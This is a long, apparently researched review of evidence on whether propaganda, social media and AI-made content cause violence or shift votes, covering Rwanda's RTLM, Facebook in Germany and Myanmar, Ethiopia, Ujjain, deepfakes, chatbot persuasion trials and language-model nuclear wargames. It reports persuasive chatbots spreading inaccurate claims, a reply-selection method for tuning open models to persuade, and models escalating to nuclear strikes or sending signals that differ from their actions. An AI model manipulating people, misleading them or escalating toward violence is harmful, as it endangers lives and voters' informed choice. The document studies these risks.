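Few Rwandans had a television and many could not read a newspaper, so most got their news from the radio. The most popular station was Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which members of the extremist movement had set up in 1993. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches and demanded their extermination. They also told listeners that the new government would not protect Tutsis or punish anyone who killed them, and that Hutus who refused to take part could expect to be treated as accomplices of the enemy.

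*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate how many people joined the killing because of the radio station RTLM. The station had a strong transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a weak one in the capital, Kigali. Two villages in the same commune (the level of local government above the village) may be equally high and equally far from the transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one while the other hears RTLM clearly. The position of the ridge has nothing to do with how much the villagers hate Tutsis, so if the village with reception produces more killers, the broadcasts are the likely reason.

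He made this comparison across 1,065 villages. Software that radio engineers use gave him the share of each village that RTLM could reach. To count participants, he used prosecutions in the gacaca courts, local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to deal with hundreds of thousands of suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly militia members, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. Slightly simplified, his main equation is:

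log(people prosecuted) = β × radio coverage + controls + commune effect + error

Coverage runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The controls include the village's altitude and distance from the transmitter, because the station's owners may have put their transmitters where they expected a receptive audience. The commune effect removes whatever villages in the same commune have in common. The remaining differences in coverage come mostly from hills that happen to block the signal. The estimated coefficient on coverage, β, is about 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a village with full coverage had roughly 65% more people prosecuted than a village with none.

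Yanagizawa-Drott found no link between the accidental part of the coverage and features such as population density or distance to a main road, which might otherwise explain why villages with good reception had more prosecutions. He also ran the same test on Radio Rwanda, the other national station, which was much less extreme, and found no effect. If reception itself led to more prosecutions, for instance because people with radios later heard more about the courts, Radio Rwanda should have had an effect too. A household survey that didn't depend on the courts also showed more deaths among the children of surviving women in places that RTLM reached.

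The broadcasts also affected villages that could not hear them. Militia violence was higher where more people within 10 kilometres had reception. Adding up the effects, he estimated that RTLM caused 29% of participation in militia violence and 6.5% of participation in individual violence, which together make up 9.9% of all participants, or about 51,000 people. Most of the effect on militias came through neighbouring villages.

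Interviews with perpetrators help to explain this. The political scientist Scott Straus spoke to more than 200, and most said that radio was not the main reason they joined. He concluded that the broadcasts had spurred on some hard-liners, who then went from place to place recruiting other men. A farmer who joined because a gang came to his door could truthfully tell an interviewer that radio was not why he joined, even if RTLM's broadcasts had spurred on the gang's leader.

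### From participants to deaths

These figures count people prosecuted, because Rwanda has no reliable national record of deaths by village. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, an estimate that Yanagizawa-Drott himself calls speculative.

The true number could be much higher. Militias and other armed groups were a small minority of the perpetrators but probably did most of the killing, and the radio had its greatest effect on militias. If these groups did nearly all of it, and deaths rose in line with their numbers, the radio would account for 29% of 500,000 deaths, or 145,000. The number could also be much lower. Straus found that the average attacking group had 116 people, and a group of 100 could probably have killed just as many unarmed families. In that case, the extra participants would have caused few additional deaths.

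The estimate is also based on whether people could receive the broadcasts, not on whether they listened. Only about a third of households in the communes studied owned a radio. If people whose reception was blocked by a hill listened at the house of a neighbour who had reception, the comparison understates the station's effect. The calculation assumes that nothing else would have changed without RTLM, but the organisers might have found another way to spread their orders.

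Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other governments to jam the station. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million. American officials decided against jamming, and opponents cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. Even if the broadcasts caused only a tenth of the deaths in Yanagizawa-Drott's speculative estimate, jamming that worked from the start would have cost about $800 per life saved.

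This is strong evidence that propaganda can lead tens of thousands more people to take part in a mass killing. It is weaker evidence about AI, partly because it is old, but also because RTLM's listeners correctly learned from it that the state wanted Tutsis dead. Rwanda's prime minister spoke on the station. A deepfake of a prime minister might give the same impression for a few hours, but the real one can deny it on air, and her police can still arrest people. RTLM was effective without AI, though genocidal governments could use AI to write and translate their propaganda.

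### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz's *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019) extends the comparison of reception to social media, using internet outages in Germany much as the Rwanda research used hills that blocked radio signals. Germany took in around a million refugees in 2015 and 2016, and campaigners recorded 3,335 incidents against them between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds involved damage to refugee homes. The rest included 534 assaults, 225 cases of arson and 339 incidents at demonstrations.

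To measure hostility online, Müller and Schwarz counted the posts containing the word "Flüchtling" (refugee) each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party opposed to immigration. They then looked up where the page's users lived, and asked whether a national surge in such posts came with a larger rise in attacks in the places that had more of these users:

attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD page users per head × national refugee posts that week) + controls + municipality effect + week effect + error

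The municipality effect removes permanent differences, such as a town that always has more neo-Nazis. The week effect removes anything that affects the whole country at once. The estimated β was positive, meaning that attacks rose more in places with more AfD page users when there were more refugee posts. Bochum and Hannover, for example, differ by about one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in AfD page users per head. Between a quiet week for refugee posts and a busy one, the extra rise in attacks in the city with more users was about 35% of the average rate.

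Marginal Revolution's blog post *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), which drew on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, had already criticized an earlier draft. It pointed out that the largest spike in the data followed the New Year's harassment attacks in Cologne. Anger over Cologne could have caused both the Facebook posts and the violence. The post also questioned the use of AfD page users as a measure of Facebook use, quoting Müller and Schwarz's admission that places with many of them differ from others in many ways. Müller and Schwarz already had a second measure in that draft, the number of local users of the page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, and the 2019 version reports similar results with it. When Euronews (2018) asked about this choice, one of them replied that no measure would ever be perfect, and that they would have used local data on Facebook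 use if there had been any.

Internet outages provide a better answer to the Cologne objection. If anger over the news explained everything, attacks should rise as much in towns without internet as elsewhere. Müller and Schwarz identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. In those cases, attacks were about 70% below average, and the link between refugee posts and attacks disappeared. In the eight weeks when Facebook had major outages, attacks were about 40% lower across the country, and the extra rise in places with many AfD page users also disappeared.

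These numbers are less solid than they look because they rest on very few attacks. The average municipality had 0.007 attacks a week, so 313 outage weeks at that rate would contain about two attacks, and a 70% fall would mean roughly one attack instead of two. Müller and Schwarz tested whether the result was due to luck by generating 500 sets of imaginary outages, and 97% of those gave a weaker result than the real ones. They also got similar results with a broader measure that covered more than 1,200 outages. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, and a 40% fall over a whole week seems too large for Facebook failures that usually last a few hours.

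The journal version by Müller and Schwarz (2021) kept the outage method and added that right-wing social media posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, reran Müller and Schwarz's similar study of Twitter in the United States and confirmed that one standard deviation more Twitter use was associated with a 32% rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes. A rerun can catch errors in the computation, but it doesn't correct flaws in the original design.

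Even if the German result is right, it doesn't measure deaths, because the database separates arson from assault but has no category for killings. More attacks probably mean a higher risk of death, since arson in a home full of sleeping people could easily kill, but the study can't show how much higher. It also can't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because a Facebook outage cuts users off from the ranked feed and also from their private groups and the messages in which they might plan an attack. Müller and Schwarz say they do not claim that social media causes such crimes "out of thin air", only that it helps hatred from other sources to spread.

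### Ranking algorithms and the killings in Myanmar

Myanmar is the case people most often cite as proof that an algorithm helped cause mass killing. In August 2017, after insurgents from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, attacked police posts, the army swept through Rakhine State, burning villages and killing Rohingya. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate, and called for prosecutors to investigate senior generals for genocide.

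The mission also criticised Facebook, which for most people online in Myanmar was the internet. It called Facebook a useful instrument for those spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. It didn't estimate how many deaths Facebook had contributed to, but asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to violence. It also regretted that Facebook had not given it figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

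Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted anti-Rohingya content and that its owner, Meta, owed the victims compensation. Much of the evidence came from internal documents disclosed by a former employee, Frances Haugen. In one from 2019, staff wrote that they had compelling evidence that recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant part of the reason hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2020 that, according to an internal presentation from 2016, 64% of people who joined extremist groups on Facebook did so because of its recommendation tools.

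The evidence on amplification by Facebook is fairly good, partly because it comes from the company's own researchers. The evidence that amplification led to killings is weaker. Soldiers did most of the killing in an organised campaign, and soldiers ordered to burn a village don't need a ranked feed to prompt them. Hatred of the Rohingya also long predated Facebook's popularity. In 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online, violence in Rakhine killed about 200 people and drove more than 100,000 from their homes.

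Facebook could still have added to the deaths. Local civilians joined in some of the attacks, and the army ran a covert propaganda operation on the platform, which suggests that its officers thought public opinion mattered. Generals who expected protests at home might have held back. To test this, researchers could compare townships that got mobile coverage earlier or later because of terrain, much as the hills allowed in Rwanda. They would also need Facebook's data on what people there saw, which the company has not made public.

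Facebook has admitted some fault in Myanmar but has never accepted that its algorithms caused deaths. In August 2018 it banned the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and other officials. That November, after commissioning an outside assessment, it agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. When Amnesty published its report in 2022, Meta said that it supported efforts to hold the army to account, and pointed to changes in its work in Myanmar. Refugees had also asked the company to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps, but it refused, saying that it doesn't directly engage in philanthropy.

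### The killing of Meareg Amare in Ethiopia

It's easier to ask what would have happened without online posts when there is a single victim. Meareg Amare, a member of Ethiopia's Tigrayan minority, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021, during the war between the government and Tigrayan forces, people on Facebook posted his name and photograph with false accusations and details that would help someone find him. His son Abrham reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November armed men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Eight days later, Facebook told Abrham that one of the posts had broken its rules.

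Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, together with a legal adviser at Amnesty and a Kenyan rights group. They sued there because moderators in Nairobi had handled content from Ethiopia. They want a compensation fund of more than a billion dollars for victims, more moderators and changes to the algorithm. Meta replied that its rules forbid incitement, that it invests heavily in enforcing them, and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court rejected the argument about its power and allowed the case to go ahead. The ruling did not decide whether Facebook helped to cause the professor's death.

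To prove this, the family would need to show that the gunmen, or whoever sent them, had seen the posts. The professor was well known in the city, and Tigrayans there were in danger whether or not anyone had written about them. The claim about the algorithm also requires showing that it brought the posts to the killers, who might have seen them on a page they already followed. The family has a simpler complaint that doesn't involve the algorithm. Someone reported the posts to the company, which left them up, and the professor was dead within weeks. If the posts led the gunmen to him, prompt removal might have saved his life even on a platform that showed posts in chronological order.

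### AI-made videos and the riot in Ujjain

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, people wrote the posts and the software only helped spread them. In Ujjain, a city in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, police say the content was made with AI.

The dispute concerned the Shahi Masjid, an old mosque that stood partly in the way of a road the city wanted to widen before a huge Hindu festival in 2028. On 9 September 2026 the state's High Court permitted the removal of part of the building. The administration said this part was about nine feet long and four feet wide, according to Mehta (2026) in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed*. A commentary in the Free Press Journal (2026) describes it as a three-foot overhang.

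A clip on social media showed an excavator flattening the entire mosque. The city's police chief called it "completely false", according to Free Press Journal's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Clash*. Other messages drew parallels with the Babri mosque in Ayodhya, which a Hindu mob tore down in 1992, setting off riots that killed about 2,000 people across India. NDTV's *How Misleading AI Videos, Images On Mosque Demolition Fuelled Ujjain Unrest* reports that an Instagram post on Sunday 27 September urged people to gather near the mosque, and that a man in another video allegedly asked them to come at 2 am.

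Thousands of people gathered that Sunday night. Community representatives negotiated with officials until about 4 or 5 am and agreed that the mosque's committee would remove the disputed part itself. When the work began on Monday morning, another section of the crowd protested and some people threw stones at the police, who responded with tear gas and a baton charge. Six policemen were injured. None of the reports mentions a death or gives the number of protesters hurt. By Monday evening, committee members were taking down the disputed part.

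Police first opened a case against ten people, five of them social media influencers. By Tuesday, there were eight cases and more than 30 accused, according to the Hindi newspaper *Nai Dunia* (2026). Investigators arrested 15 people and examined more than 100 Instagram accounts.

The commentary in the Free Press Journal claims that the fabricated video did more to mobilise the crowd than any real order from the administration. That goes well beyond the evidence. The crowd had a real grievance, since the authorities did intend to remove part of a mosque, and a call to assemble at 2 am doesn't require AI. The reports also don't establish when the fake videos appeared or how many of the stone-throwers had watched them. The police had just used tear gas on protesters at a mosque, so they had an interest in saying that fake videos had deceived the crowd. They may well be right that the videos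 misled some of the younger members of the mosque's committee, but an outsider can't tell whether Monday would have been peaceful without them.

Ujjain fits the first few steps of the route from manipulation to violence. Somebody made a fake that played on a religious minority's deepest fear, it spread, and an angry crowd came out. The later steps did not happen, perhaps because of luck, the committee's willingness to do the work itself, or the large number of police there.

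### Whether an AI-made political fake has killed anyone

There is no well-documented case of an AI-made political fake causing a death. One may have happened somewhere with few reporters, or in a riot where nobody checked which videos the killers had seen. But journalists and fact-checkers have been looking for such a case for years, and a clear one would have attracted a great deal of attention.

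Fakes made without AI have preceded killings. In 2018, mobs in India killed more than twenty people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One popular clip showed a man on a motorcycle snatching a child off the street. It came from a Pakistani safety film, and somebody had cut off the ending, in which the kidnappers return the child. The edit took a few minutes with an ordinary video editor. WhatsApp didn't rank posts by predicted interest either, and people forwarded the clip to their families because they were frightened for their children.

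These killings suggest that AI is not what makes a fake deadly. The clip worked because parents already feared kidnappers and trusted the people who sent it, and a more realistic picture would have added little. AI could still raise the number of such cases by letting anyone make a suitable video for any local quarrel within minutes. No old footage of the Ujjain mosque falling down could have existed, so someone without AI would have had to use pictures of another building, and locals might have noticed. If there are many more attempts, even a small chance of death per attempt could add up. Nobody has measured that chance, and one riot without a death is too little evidence to estimate it.

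### Real deaths dismissed as fakes

AI can also do harm when the evidence is genuine. After the missile strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was real. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) open their article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, with this photograph. They argue that the mere existence of generative AI lets every side in a war dismiss evidence of its own crimes, and that bereaved families then have to prove that their dead existed.

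They give a similar example from Gaza. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old who had fled northern Gaza, went online to raise money for food. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled, which they had learned to treat as a sign of AI. Cheap blankets often carry nonsense English. He spent hours persuading strangers that he was real. If people like him get less money as a result, some of them could go hungry, although nobody has counted such cases.

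The article's most direct link to deaths concerns warnings. During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, many Iranians thought their government was exaggerating the danger, since it had lied to them for decades. Israel's messages telling people to leave parts of Tehran were often vague or arrived in the middle of the night, and Iranians distrusted those too. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages then circulated alongside real ones. A family that ignores a genuine warning because the last one was fake may die in the next strike. Alimardani and Rigot don't identify such a family, and they argue from cases rather than measurements. By their account the distrust came before the fakes, so AI would be at most a contributing cause. To estimate the number of deaths, a researcher would have to ask surviving neighbours why people stayed at home.

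An older case did end in deaths. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from view for weeks. At New Year he appeared in a video, looking stiff and strange, and some of his opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers tried to overthrow him, and government forces killed two of them. Later forensic tests found no sign that the video was faked. The soldiers said on the radio that the speech had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. A real video of a sick man could have raised the same doubts, so the deepfake claims may not have affected what the soldiers did.

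## Experiments on how far AI can change political opinions

The rumours that President Bongo's video was a deepfake reached all of Gabon, which left no unexposed group for comparison. Experimenters can create such a group by choosing at random who talks to a chatbot and who doesn't. This gives firmer evidence about causes than studies that rely on hills or internet outages, though so far only about small outcomes.

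### Measuring persuasion

In a typical experiment, a participant rates her agreement with a statement, such as "the government should build more council housing", from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns her either to a chatbot instructed to change her mind or to a control group, which might chat about something harmless. Then she rates the statement again.

persuasion effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

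The control group matters because answers also drift for reasons other than persuasion. If both groups start at 45, and the persuasion group ends at 56 while the control group ends at 46, the effect is 10 points, not 11.

Researchers usually report these effects in percentage points, which are easy to misread. A 10-point average effect could mean that everybody moved from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale of support and remained opposed, or that one person in ten jumped from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't move. Only the second would matter much in an election.

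### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments of this kind appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a position on one of 707 issues. The chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training moved them by an estimated 15.9 points.

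Giving the models information about each participant, such as age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters by finding each one's weak spot. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points.

Training a model specifically to persuade could have a larger effect. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a program that predicted how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A company that bars its own chatbot from writing propaganda can't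 stop someone from using this method with a freely available model on a laptop.

The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. David Rand, a senior author, made the same point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), adding that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

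As the models became more persuasive, their claims also became less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, according to an automated checker that agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers. But when GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, was told to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more convincing. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones. A campaign that only wants to win the argument could therefore spread a lot of false information without intending to lie.

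### Chatbots against debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than the people campaigns already employ, which the evidence above does not establish. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

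The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the ten policy issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

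| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | | about 13 to 14 points |

No individual human did reliably better than the average AI. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate.

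This limits how far the result applies to politics. The experiment disabled copying and pasting, but a human propagandist could paste in long replies from prepared text. Typing speed also gives no advantage in door-to-door canvassing.

The last of the four experiments measured a real action, though one that cost participants very little. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

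The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and no effect on donations remained either. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect was left after a month. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one in the spring.

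### Voters before real elections

People may hold stronger opinions about Donald Trump than about planning law, so Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters shortly before elections. They published the results in Nature on the same day as the Science study. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 Americans ahead of the 2024 presidential election, asked how likely each was to vote for Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly assigned each one a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates.

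The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, but The Doctor Will See You Now gives 1.51. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025). A Trump supporter who moved from 10 to 14 on such a scale would still support Trump.

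The effects were larger, at about 10 points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. In Canada the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from citing facts, which fits the Science study. According to one published summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

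Czarnek described the American effects as roughly four times those of traditional political advertising in 2016 and 2020. But that advertising had very weak effects, and the comparison is between a conversation people agreed to have and adverts they may have paid little attention to.

### Paid volunteers and people scrolling past

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for a paid study. In 2026, the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour and excluded people who failed an attention check. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nature Asia points out that Lin's participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, and that its effect on real politics is therefore unclear.

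Unlike participants in the experiments, ordinary voters haven't agreed to take part in a conversation. They can close a message after a few words, as people who find politics boring often do. After a conversation, they will also see the other side's adverts and talk to family, whereas participants gave their second rating immediately.

In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many of them must have found the conversation interesting. However, these participants had chosen to spend an afternoon answering surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues thought the biggest obstacle to AI persuasion might be that few people would hold long political discussions with a machine outside a study.

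### The arithmetic of a close election

Suppose a candidate is losing an election by 50,000 votes. She needs 25,000 of her opponent's voters to switch, because each switch takes a vote from him and gives one to her. If a conversation with her chatbot switches 2% of the people who have it, then:

conversations needed = 25,000 ÷ 0.02 = 1.25 million

The 2% is invented. The 3.9 points from the American experiment can't be used in its place because they measure a shift in an average, not how many people switched sides. The calculation also assumes that all 1.25 million people began as her opponent's supporters. If half of them already supported her, she would need 2.5 million conversations. If instead the conversations took place ten months before the vote, and the number of switches faded as much as opinions did in the 2026 follow-up, to about 14% of its original level, she would need almost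 9 million.

Holding 1.25 million conversations would take the whole careers of about 125 of the canvassers in the 2026 experiments. A chatbot could do it easily, and the hard part would be finding the people. If one in fifty people who get a text message answers it and keeps talking, the campaign has to text 62.5 million people. A national American campaign could do that. But close elections are often decided by a single state, and in a state with 5 million voters the chatbot would need to talk to a quarter of them.

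Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of political campaigns using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, and they write that American campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle. They don't give the number of voters who answered an AI and kept talking, which the calculation requires, and billions of messages could lead to very few conversations.

### Views are not changed votes

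Researchers mostly have counts of views for deepfakes and other fakes on social media. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a report from McGill University, describes a network of 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026 they posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million views. Most of the videos were about Canada and its trade war with the United States.

The operators used AI to replace the voices and redraw the lips in footage of real influencers. In June, for example, an American named Ashley Hetherington posted a video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an account called Raven looped 21 seconds of it forwards and backwards for more than three minutes, making her appear to talk about Canadian job losses and the independence referendum in Alberta. The network's most-watched story, with 5.1 million plays, was about a "48-hour ultimatum" that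 President Trump never issued. TikTok's label for AI content appeared on only 4% of the videos made from real creators' footage.

Getting 25,000 switched votes out of 22.1 million plays would require about one play in 900 to switch somebody's vote. That might sound achievable, but there are several reasons to doubt that anything like it happened:

- A play is not a person. Someone who saw forty of the videos counts forty times, and so might someone who scrolled past each of them after a second.
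- Many of the viewers couldn't vote in Canada. The network had 16,055 TikTok followers registered there and 14,467 in the United States.
- The videos argued both sides. One account used a single clip of the same man to claim in one video that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States.
- A Canadian who was already furious about American tariffs may have enjoyed a video about them without changing her mind about anything.

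The comments suggest that the fakes deceived people. Only 6.3% of commenters called the videos inauthentic or propaganda, according to Head Topics' *McGill report says deepfake network spreads false U.S.-Canada trade war content*, and one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person. But most viewers never comment, and those who noticed the fake may have moved on. TikTok and Meta removed the accounts after the report, according to The Straits Times' *Aim is to 'polarise'*. Steel doesn't know the network's purpose and found no visible way for it to make money.

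A single fake can also reach millions. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) traces a video that falsely shows Mark Carney announcing car regulations. The video first appeared just before Canada's 2025 election. Fact-checkers debunked it and it was eventually taken down, but influencers kept repeating the claim.

Counts of incidents give even less information about votes than counts of views. The privacy software company Surfshark found 235 election deepfakes in news reports from 46 countries, according to IT-Online. It counted 34 in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 28 in all of 2024, a presidential election year. The rise could reflect more fakes or more reporters looking for them, and a clip that two hundred people watched counts the same as one that two million watched.

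### Whether the fears about elections were exaggerated

There are fairly strong reasons to doubt that AI can change political opinions on a large scale. Chatbots that change minds need several minutes with a willing listener, which fakes that reach millions don't get. Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. Rival campaigns can buy the same models, so their effects may partly cancel out. Alarm about AI can also reach more people than the AI content itself. Media Ecosystem Observatory (2024) investigated newly created bot accounts on X whose posts were probably written by a cheap or badly instructed language model. Very few Canadians saw the original posts, and their direct effect was negligible, but discussion of the incident attracted millions of views.

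The 2026 experimenters accept part of this. They point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so audience size can matter more than the quality of the argument.

The sceptics' best point, that it is hard to get people to listen, applies less to general chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, and some ask about politics. A voter who asks a chatbot which party has the better health policy is already willing to listen, and she may come back every day. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from fading. If chatbots do persuade voters this way, the advantage might go to the company that owns the chatbot and decides which positions it will argue for, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues raise. Rival campaigns could not cancel out that advantage by buying the same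 model.

Lin's American experiment took place in 2024, when few campaigns could have run such a chatbot, so the lack of a proven effect on past elections is weak evidence about later ones. An effect would also be hard to prove, because votes are secret and nobody can rerun an election without the chatbot.

On balance, the fear that deepfakes have already decided elections looks exaggerated. Researchers have hardly tested whether chatbots that people choose to consult could sway elections, and a shift of a point or two would be enough to decide a close race.

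### From a changed opinion to a death

None of these experiments measured violence, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve one in which a chatbot urged people to attack their neighbours.

Even with permission, the experiment would probably be too small to detect the effect. If a chatbot turned one listener in 100,000 into a killer, a study with 76,977 participants, the size of the 2025 experiments, would most likely produce one killer or none. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or chance had caused a single case. If 10 million people used the same chatbot, it would produce about a hundred killers.

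Average opinions are a poor guide to such rare people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information, the kind that best changed opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. Survey participants also typed alone, whereas many of the Rwandan farmers had a gang at the door. Researchers can infer very little from a 13-point shift in a participant's views on taxation about what she would do if a gang came to hers.

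Changes in opinion could also lead to deaths if AI helped elect a government that then started a war. Such a war could kill far more people than any riot, but attributing the deaths to AI would require showing that the chatbot changed the election result and that the losing candidate would not have started that war or a different one.

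## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

A government could ask a language model for advice about a war, or in principle let one make the decisions. Researchers cannot experiment with a real nuclear crisis, so they use wargames, in which players act for governments and pick moves under fixed rules. In the studies below, the players are language models. Saying that a model "chose" an attack means that it was given a description of a crisis and a list of options, and it produced text naming the attack.

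### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model run eight imaginary countries for 14 one-day turns. They tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even in games that began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons.

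In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same scenario. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 picked 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 picked 10 and GPT-4o picked 9. All three were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon do the targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether experts would use nuclear weapons less readily than models.

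### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a game specifically about nuclear war. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each model led one of two imaginary superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at the same time and saw each other's signal and action only after the turn was over. A false signal therefore could not mislead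 the opponent on the same turn, but signals affected how much the opponent trusted later ones.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder, a ranked list of steps in a crisis from protest to full nuclear war. The American strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in 1965 with a ladder of 44 rungs, and Payne's version has 30.

| Level | Number of options | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
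| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | 1 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions, border attacks, all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear warnings, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats of a strategic attack, such as one on major cities |
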